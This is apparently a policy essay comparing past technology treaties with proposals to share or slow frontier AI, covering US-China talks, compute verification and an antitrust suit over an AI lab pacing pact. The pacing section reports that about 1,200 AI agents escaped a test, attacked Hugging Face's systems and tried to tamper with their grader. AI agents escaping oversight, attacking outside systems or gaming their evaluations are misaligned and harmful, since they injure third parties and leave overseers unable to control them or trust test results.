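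The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 the members without nuclear weapons could have refused to renew it until the nuclear powers made real progress on disarmament. They gave up this leverage, the strongest they had, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for more promises, including a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and it is still not in force.

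Countries without nuclear weapons did better on peaceful nuclear technology. Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands all enrich uranium at home, although the main exporters began to coordinate restrictions on sensitive technology after India's 1974 nuclear test.

An AI version of this bargain might give countries cheap access to frontier models if they promised not to train their own. In the nuclear case, Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on limits because, once each could survive an attack and retaliate, another warhead added little. If every improvement in AI remains valuable, the leaders will have less reason to stop, and countries that have promised not to train their own models will fall further behind each year.

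### Seabed mining

The closest precedent for sharing AI concerns nodules on the ocean floor that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Many of them lie in international waters. In the 1970s a few companies from industrialised countries were developing equipment to collect them, and poorer countries feared that those companies would take the best sites before anyone else could compete.

The *Convention on the Law of the Sea*, which a United Nations conference (1982) adopted after nine years of talks, addressed this fear directly. Part XI set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining, and an international mining company called the Enterprise. Annex III made licences conditional on sharing technology.

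A company that wanted a licence had to promise to license its technology, including designs, manuals and training, to the Enterprise on request. The Enterprise would pay a fair commercial price, and could make the request only if it could not buy something equally good on the open market. The company could use another firm's machine that was not on general sale only if that firm promised in writing to supply the Enterprise too. These duties would have lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. An AI equivalent would require OpenAI to license its training methods to an international lab, and might stop it from using a supplier's custom chips unless the lab could get them too.

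Each applicant also had to find a site large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or developing countries. Since the applicant did not know which part it would keep, it had no reason to make one worse than the other.

Finally, the Authority would normally refuse an application that gave one country too many of the unreserved sites. One test limited the country to an area equal to 30% of a 400,000-square-kilometre circle, about 700 kilometres across, around the proposed site. The other limited it to 2% of the whole seabed open to ordinary applicants. The Authority could make exceptions if it saw no danger of a monopoly. For comparison, a 30% limit on one country's share of AI compute would force a drastic change, since most AI compute is in the United States.

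President Reagan said in January 1982 that he would support ratifying the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea if negotiators met certain conditions, such as dropping the compulsory transfer of private technology (Reagan Library, 1982). The changes they made did not satisfy him. In July he objected that the rules would deter seabed mining, give the United States too little say, let amendments bind it without its approval, and fail to assure future miners access to sites. He also objected that national liberation movements might share the proceeds (Reagan Library, 1982). His *President's Ocean Policy Statement, March 10, 1983* (1983) confirmed that the United States would not sign.

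### What the 1994 agreement removed and kept

The convention needed 60 ratifications, and nearly all of them came from developing countries. The sixtieth arrived in November 1993, so the convention would take effect a year later without most of the countries able to mine. UN talks to win over the industrialised countries, under way since 1990, now became urgent and in July 1994 produced an agreement that rewrote much of the bargain.

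| Rule in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|
| Companies must license technology to the Enterprise | Removed. The Enterprise and developing countries must buy it on the open market or form joint ventures, and the Authority can only ask companies and their governments to cooperate |
| Limits on total seabed production | Removed |
| Members pay for the Enterprise's first mine | Removed. The Enterprise must start with joint ventures |
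| A fixed scale of payments, starting at $1 million a year | Removed. Payments must be similar to those for mining on land |
| A review conference whose amendments could bind every member | Removed |
| Part of each site reserved for the Enterprise or developing countries | Kept, but the company that found the site gets the first chance at a joint venture there, and can apply for the site if the Enterprise has not done so after 15 years |
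| Limits on one country's share of sites | Kept |

The agreement also gave industrialised countries more power over the Authority. If the United States joined, it would be guaranteed one of the four seats on the 36-member Council reserved for large consumers of minerals. Any three of those four members could block most decisions. As a member, the United States could also block mining rules by itself, because the Council adopts them by consensus. Once the Authority's technical commission had recommended approving an application, the Council could reject it only by a two-thirds majority that included a majority of each group.

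UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*, a page arguing for ratification, says these changes met all of Reagan's objections, and the Agreement's text largely supports this. Developing countries had given up compulsory technology transfer mainly to bring in the industrialised countries. Most of those countries then joined, and the United Nations counts 172 parties to the convention. But the US Senate has never voted on it, and Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) confirms that the United States, the most powerful industrialised country, was still not a party in January 2026.

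Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, and the Authority still has no final rules for it. The United States now intends to license mining on its own, under a 1980 law. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the US government published new rules in January 2026. The next day, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. Part of that area is already covered by contracts between the Authority and the firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga. According to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), the firm expected a decision by mid-December.

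The seabed mining precedent is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty to share AI. Like AI, seabed mining involved private companies with valuable technology, a few countries in the lead and many others afraid of exclusion. The United States refused to sign in 1982 because American companies expected to be among the first to mine, even though nobody had started yet, which should have made agreement easier. However, poorer countries had almost nothing that seabed miners needed, while American AI companies depend on foreign chip suppliers. If those suppliers made sharing a condition of sale, refusal would hurt the United States far more than it did in 1982.

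### The Washington Naval Treaty

Treaties have sometimes restrained the countries that led in a technology. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were starting a race to build battleships, the most expensive weapons of their day. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

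Both leading naval powers made substantial concessions. Britain, whose navy had been the strongest in the world for over a century, accepted equality with the United States. The United States abandoned most of the battleships it was building, although it could probably have outbuilt everyone within a few years. Money was a major reason, since Congress did not want to pay for the race and Britain was deep in debt.

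The treaty also fixed a hierarchy among navies. Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%, partly because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that it would settle for less. But Japan may have gained from the treaty. Its economy was so much smaller than America's that an unlimited naval race could have left it further behind, and the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

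The limits on battleships lasted about 14 years. During that time, navies competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Finke notes that several members violated the treaty, some only in spirit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

An AI treaty modelled on the Washington naval limits would fix each country's share of compute. If the shares followed the present distribution, China would get far less than the United States and would be unlikely to agree. Only five of the powers at the Washington conference signed the naval limits, so countries such as Germany and Kenya might likewise have no say in an AI treaty. Compliance would also be harder to check. Foreign spies could watch a shipyard during the years it took to build a battleship, but a company can improve its training methods without building anything.

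### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries made and used most of them, and the American company DuPont was the largest producer. China and India were just beginning to make refrigerators in large numbers. They feared having to give up a cheap chemical and buy substitutes from the foreign companies that had caused most of the damage.

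The original Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but little money, and China and India stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, financed by rich countries, to pay the extra cost of switching away from CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and neither group can outvote the other. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, which made it costly to stay out.

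Finke counts 198 states that have ratified the protocol, and they have phased out nearly all of the chemicals it originally covered. But access to the substitutes was uneven. Indian companies that wanted to make a leading replacement refrigerant complained about the price and conditions of the licence, and the fund could not force a patent holder to sell.

Governments could set up a fund like the Montreal Protocol's to pay for compute, or for access to approved models, in countries that agreed not to train dangerous ones. The incentives would be harder to copy. DuPont could make money from substitutes for CFCs, so the US government lost little by banning CFCs. China and India had bargaining power because they could have ruined the ozone layer for everyone. Most countries without frontier AI have no comparable threat. A substitute would also have to be nearly as useful as the AI it replaced,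 which is doubtful if the treaty bans superintelligence and a government believes superintelligence would let it dominate the world.

### How far the comparison goes

| Agreement | Who led | What others were to get | What happened | Similarity to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, with a monopoly | Shared ownership through an international authority | The Soviet Union refused, and built a bomb | Strong on who goes first, but the leader's government owned the technology |
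| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five nuclear powers | Civilian technology and talks on disarmament | Few new nuclear powers, and a lasting division | Strong on access without control |
| Law of the Sea, 1982 and 1994 | Companies from a few industrialised countries | Technology, reserved sites and limits on monopoly | The transfer rule went, and the United States still stayed out | Strong on private technology, but the industry never took off |
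| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States | Fixed shares for three other powers | The limits held for about 14 years | Moderate, since ships are slow to build and easy to count |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemical companies in rich countries | More time, and money for substitutes | Nearly every country switched | Weak, since CFCs brought no military power |

Treaties have sometimes restrained the leading powers, and the Washington treaty is the clearest example. The Montreal Protocol is another, because the largest producers accepted binding cuts and largely kept to them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker example because it stops the nuclear powers from giving their weapons away, which they seldom wanted to do. Its main success was in restraining countries such as Sweden and South Korea that might have developed their own.

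The five cases do support a narrower claim, that no leader gave up a technology it expected would let it dominate its rivals. The naval powers of 1922 kept large fleets and could still build cruisers, submarines and aircraft, which fits the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that major powers give up only weapons they can replace. The United States did offer to give up the atomic bomb, but only on terms that would have kept it ahead until the process was complete.

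Five cases are too few to estimate the odds that the next treaty will succeed, especially when people remember them because they were dramatic. Proposals abandoned before anyone drafts a text leave few records, so the true failure rate is probably higher than the table suggests. The choice of cases also affects the conclusion, since adding Intelsat would make sharing look more feasible and adding the failed competition treaties would make it look less so.

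AI changes faster than the other five technologies. The Law of the Sea treaty came into force 21 years after its conference opened. The Washington conference took less than three months, so a treaty can be negotiated quickly when only a few countries take part and the leading one wants it. But negotiators in 1922 could assume that a battleship would still matter ten years later, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months.

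People also disagree about whether AI is harder to control than nuclear technology. Ferguson thinks it is, because open-weight models, chips and drone parts are already widespread and easy to hide. Belfield points out that each export-controlled nuclear-related good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. They are mostly talking about different things. Ferguson is right that no treaty could take drones and existing models away from everyone who has them, but a treaty on the largest training runs would have fewer suppliers to watch than the nuclear treaty does.

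Finally, software is easy to copy, so sharing AI is far cheaper than sharing any of the earlier technologies. The United States could not have given every member of the Seabed Authority a mining ship, but it could give them all a frontier model for the price of the computers to run it. Sharing is also irreversible, because a government that has handed over a model's weights cannot get them back if the treaty collapses.

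## Whether the United States and China would agree, and could check each other

A treaty on frontier AI would do little without the United States and China. In 2026 they arranged their first official dialogue on AI since Donald Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious accidents, but neither has agreed to limit the AI it builds.

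### What the two governments have accepted

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Despite its name, the dialogue covers AI in general. Trump's government now calls all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's State Council announced the same two steps in nearly the same words but kept the term "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

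The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, points out that both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas the United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. Specialists who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA suggested examples such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Both would also be tempted to keep quiet, since an accident can reveal how capable a secret model is.

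Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement, and "involved" could mean as little as an officer having ten seconds to approve a target that a machine has chosen.

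BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which VOA's account does not mention. Before the meeting, Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

None of this limits development, so either country can still train models of any size, automate its AI research and keep the results to itself. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

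### Why neither government will slow down

Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wants to protect the American lead, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that weeks earlier he had asked American companies not to slow down, so that the country could stay ahead of China. He also told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", quoted in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

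Trump has conceded that AI has "some bad elements", but he calls the wider alarm about it a "hoax". A leader who thinks he is winning and disaster is unlikely has little reason to sign a treaty.

Xi sounds more cautious. He said in Washington that both countries have "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, but he did not propose a limit on development. Trump wrote before the summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", though Beijing has not put it so bluntly. Xi asked that the two countries use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds more like a complaint about American export controls than an offer to slow down.

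Chinese state media and commentators are suspicious of American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected more American restrictions, which they thought would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Anyone who believes this would probably see a compute cap as another attempt to hold China back. The United States gave them more reason for suspicion by tightening its controls on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting.

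The size of the gap between the two countries also makes a deal harder. McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, though, expect uncertainty about the winner to make states want limits in case they lose. That works only if leaders worry enough about losing, and both governments currently seem more interested in winning.

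These positions could change sooner than some sceptics expect. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor who shared Ansari's view could offer China a very different deal.

### What other governments have asked for

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The official list has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Some news reports counted 22 countries instead. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the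 launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Call is not binding, and the signatories do not set the thresholds or ask anyone to slow down.

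The Call has little to offer countries that fear exclusion. The leaders want to reduce risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", which would leave the present gap in place. They also want every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That might help Kenya test an American model, but Kenya would not own any of it or have a say in its development. The Call does not mention ownership or the possibility of one company or country dominating the rest. The proposed institution might still help, because other governments would learn from a meeting about a crossed threshold that a company or country was pulling ahead.

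Britain did not sign the Call at its launch but has a plan of its own. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
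- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

None of these covers who owns frontier AI or who may use it, except for the bad actors. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, but this is also help with testing. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and cannot pass binding rules, so either country could weaken the compact.

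President Emmanuel Macron of France has spoken about concentration much more directly. He wants an international organisation for AI to keep the most successful models from ending up with a few people who make decisions for all of humanity, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*. But the political leaders, AI executives and researchers he gathered in November, about 50 in all, committed instead to independent assessment of models, better sharing of alerts and more accountability for developers, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Governments seem to find it much easier to agree on safety than on power, probably because everybody can gain from fewer accidents, whereas a country that gets more control takes it from somebody else.

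### Whether two countries should write the rules

The Tribune objects that middle powers are asking for rules that include everyone, while Washington and Beijing are offering "a duopoly's switchboard". Talks on avoiding a crisis between the two could become talks on rules for everyone else. India, for example, did not sign the Call and has no place in the bilateral dialogue, so it has no say in what will count as an incident or a dangerous capability.

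The usual reply is that two parties can agree sooner than twenty. Even Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister who helped launch the Call, hopes smaller groups will take up the issue. He describes the G7 and G20 as more focused than the UN in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. An agreement between the United States and China would also cover nearly all the leading developers.

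A bilateral deal can also become the first draft of a wider treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to an 18-country committee. The other members won several changes, including the article on disarmament.

How much the duopoly matters depends on what the United States and China are negotiating. If they agreed on how to prevent accidental cyberattacks, a German hospital would be safer even though Germany had no part in the talks. But on access and ownership, both could gain by keeping other countries out. The Tribune hopes that their competition for customers will limit such collusion and give countries like India some leverage. That is plausible while both want to sell AI abroad, but less so if either decides its best models are too valuable or dangerous to sell.

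Speed is also a weak argument for excluding other countries while the United States and China agree on so little. They could add others to an incident channel now without delaying any limit on AI, because there is no such limit to delay.

### What middle powers could do alone

Other governments can regulate AI within their borders without waiting for a treaty. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to license AI systems before companies develop and release them, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch similarly says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, and that the EU and the US government could already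 do a lot by enforcing existing law.

These measures could make AI safer, but they would do little to spread control of it. The harshest, excluding a company from the market, would also deprive the country of that company's models. A developer might change its behaviour to stay in a market as large as the European Union, but it might leave Kenya if Kenya passed the same law.

Middle powers have more leverage over chips. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea has the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have, so the effect on AI would take years. Refusing to maintain those machines would affect AI sooner. A halt in memory exports would probably do so within months, because memory is already scarce.

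Using this leverage would hurt South Korea and the Netherlands. Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their best customers, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defence. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in California, so the US government could use American export law to retaliate. Boycotting only American companies would also help China, which the Dutch and South Korean governments presumably do not want.

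The suppliers also have no common position. The Netherlands signed the Call, but South Korea and Japan did not, and Taiwan is not listed as a signatory. The United States has been organising supply chains around itself through an initiative called Pax Silica, which includes India.

A modest demand would have a better chance of success than a threat to cut off supplies. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could jointly ask for guaranteed access to the models that run on their chips, or for seats on any body that enforces a limit. The United States would give up little by guaranteeing access unless it planned to withdraw it, and the suppliers should want to find out whether it does.

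### How the two could check each other

If the United States and China agreed on a compute cap, each would want proof that the other was obeying it. A public letter in July 2026 called for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules (Fortune, 2026). A verification system would probably combine four kinds of check.

Inspectors would start by recording the serial number of every AI chip at the factory, then follow each chip to its buyer. From time to time they would compare the number made with the number in declared data centres plus those scrapped. If factories had made 1,000,000 chips and inspectors could account for 985,000, the inspectors would have to look for the other 15,000. The first count would be the hardest, since factories have already shipped millions of chips without such records, and smugglers have taken some of them to China. China also makes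 its own chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

Each government would then look for data centres that the other had not declared. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that so many chips need. Electricity records and spies could also help.

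Inspectors would next have to monitor what declared data centres do. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while a model that answers customers' questions can run on small groups of chips. Inspectors could therefore look for large training runs by measuring the traffic between groups, or hinder them by physically limiting it. They could also ask the developer to save copies of the model at regular intervals during training and keep a digital fingerprint of each copy. Later they would pick some intervals at random and repeat the calculation, to see whether the declared data and code turn one copy into the next. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 20 would give inspectors a 64% chance of finding at least one falsified interval, and checking 60 would give them a 95% chance.

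Finally, inspectors would have to visit the sites. They could count the chips, look for undeclared cables, check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment and interview engineers. Secrecy causes the most trouble at this stage, because an inspector who can see everything could also steal the model. The two countries could reduce that risk by repeating calculations inside the developer's building, on a computer that both had examined. But each would have to trust that the other had not hidden anything in the computer. So far the two countries have only talked about comparing their testing methods.

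### What inspectors could miss

Small clusters are the most obvious gap, and how much they matter depends on the cap. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would need to reach each of three limits, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed. Newer chips would be faster.

| Hidden chips | Power needed | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 10²⁷ FLOP (Forethought's limit) |
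|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.6 megawatts | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 15,000 | 21 megawatts | 19 hours | 8 days | 2 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the 15,000 missing chips in the earlier example could break the treaty in less than a day. Even 400 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building, could break it given more time. With a cap of 10²⁷, a violator would need either a cluster large enough to be seen by satellite or a very long time. A high cap is much easier to verify than a low one, but it does less to prevent centralisation, because few countries outside the leading two could pay for a run that approached it. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost around $3 billion.

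Every limit becomes harder to check as algorithms improve. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take a twenty-seventh as much in three years. The 15,000 hidden chips could then train it in about a month instead of two years. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research as MIRI proposes. Research would be even harder to monitor than chips, since a better training method may be only a few pages of mathematics. Developers could also learn to spread a training run over many small sites that each looked harmless.

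Inspectors would struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work even in a data centre they could visit. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers to practice problems. From the outside, this looks very similar to answering customers' questions, and the traffic between chips may not reveal the difference. A company could also use a permitted model to write training material for a forbidden one. Inspectors would need to see the questions, the answers and the code to detect either, and these are what companies and armies most want to hide.

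The United States and China could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs for a few years, if they accepted inspectors and kept a reliable count of chips. I would not extend this judgement to a low cap on training runs or a halt on research.

### What chip counts leave out

A treaty to prevent centralisation would need information that none of these checks provide. A register of chips might record that Google or Amazon owns a data centre, but not that Anthropic rents it. It would not show who controls Anthropic. Two countries could obey the same compute cap while one of them bought every successful AI company in the other's export markets.

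Monitoring chip factories would reveal just as little about who has access to AI models. Inspectors would have to know which customers can use a lab's best model, on what terms, and how long the lab's own staff had it before others did. They would also need to know whether a government can order the lab to cut off foreigners. Some of this is in contracts and company filings, and competition authorities can already demand internal documents. A treaty could require members to collect and share this information, although companies would object that their rivals might see it.

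Governments' own use of AI would be the hardest to check. An inspector could confirm that an army has 10,000 chips without learning whether its AI obeys the law or the president.

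## Whether AI companies can slow down together without forming a cartel

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the AI they build, but the heads of several American labs say they want to slow down anyway. They have proposed versions of a pacing agreement, in which AI companies would slow the growth of capabilities while safety work catches up. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to faster rivals, but it can keep them if its rivals slow down too. Such an agreement raises concerns under competition law because cartel members also keep their customers by agreeing to limit competition.

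An agreement between AI labs to slow down could make AI safer, but it could also raise the labs' profits. Suppose each of four labs spends $2 billion on a new model every five months, or $4.8 billion a year. If they all agree to release one every ten months instead, each saves $2.4 billion a year and loses no customers to the others. Their subscribers pay the same price for slower progress. The labs would save this money even if they did no safety work in the extra months, so outsiders cannot judge their motives from the agreement alone.

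### From Amodei's essay to the White House accord

The dispute began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently got out of control. According to Holland & Knight, an American law firm, about 1,200 agents escaped from a test in July. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and they also tried to tamper with the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The plan has three steps:

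- Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Only the second step requires competitors to make promises to each other. Holland & Knight explains that the companies could limit training compute, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, it would have to pass alignment tests before its developer went further. Amodei admitted that some of this would be "legally challenging". In his essay, he asks the US government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as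 quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Other lab leaders responded the same day. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was supportive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That version of pacing would make centralisation worse, since the labs would keep improving models that only they could use.

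On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that both statements appear in a complaint that four subscribers filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers accuse the companies of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act and seek triple damages for Americans who have bought individual subscriptions since the day of Amodei's essay. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, adds that they have asked the court to ban joint limits on the pace of development, computing power and release dates. They do not object to one lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking the government for regulation or an exemption,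 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories, who include leaders of all four companies in the lawsuit, along with Meta and Nvidia. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The terms do not include slowing down, but they commit the signatories to regular meetings on safety standards.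 Four of the companies will take part in those meetings while defending a lawsuit over their cooperation.

The labs also face a lawsuit from nonprofits that think they are going too fast. On 12 November, the group asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). In the subscribers' case, SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and take them to private arbitration, but a federal judge refused to separate them, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural, and the court has yet to decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

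### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that labs might agree on for how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

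OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. The number is easy to calculate and compare if everyone tests on the same text and splits it into words or word fragments the same way.

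However, perplexity is a poor measure of some abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous model. A limit based on perplexity alone might encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning. OpenAI partly anticipates this by proposing to use perplexity alongside other tests.

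A shared measure would help both a safety agreement and a cartel, because both depend on members being able to check that the others are complying. OpenAI says its perplexity figures are competitively sensitive, but it published them anyway. Publishing them is easier to defend than sending them privately to Anthropic and Google, because customers and smaller developers can use public figures too.

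### Whether there was an agreement at all

The subscribers must prove that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. According to Stan, the subscribers' complaint relies entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. It describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

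The companies can reply that supporting an idea is different from promising to carry it out. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in September, but it says it lost ground to competitors and often doesn't know whether other labs follow comparable standards. A member of a working cartel would probably have neither complaint. Anthropic's new model also topped an independent ranking in November, so the subscribers may struggle to show that progress slowed.

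Lehane's statement is better evidence for the plaintiffs. Their case is weak if the labs spent those weeks discussing how to admit evaluators, but much stronger if they discussed release dates or training plans. The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. But a careful company would also seek legal certainty about a lawful plan, and a court that accepted this argument would discourage companies from asking.

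### When courts consider the benefits

American courts treat agreements to fix prices, share markets, rig bids or restrict output as illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn such agreements without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In 1918, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago grain exchange's rule that fixed the price for purchases after closing time, because the rule affected a small part of the trade and helped the market work.

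The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat an agreement between AI labs to slow development as a restriction on output. If the court found that the labs' only purpose was to restrict output, a safety justification would be unlikely to succeed. The labs would have a better chance of defending joint investment in safety research if each still set its own timetable.

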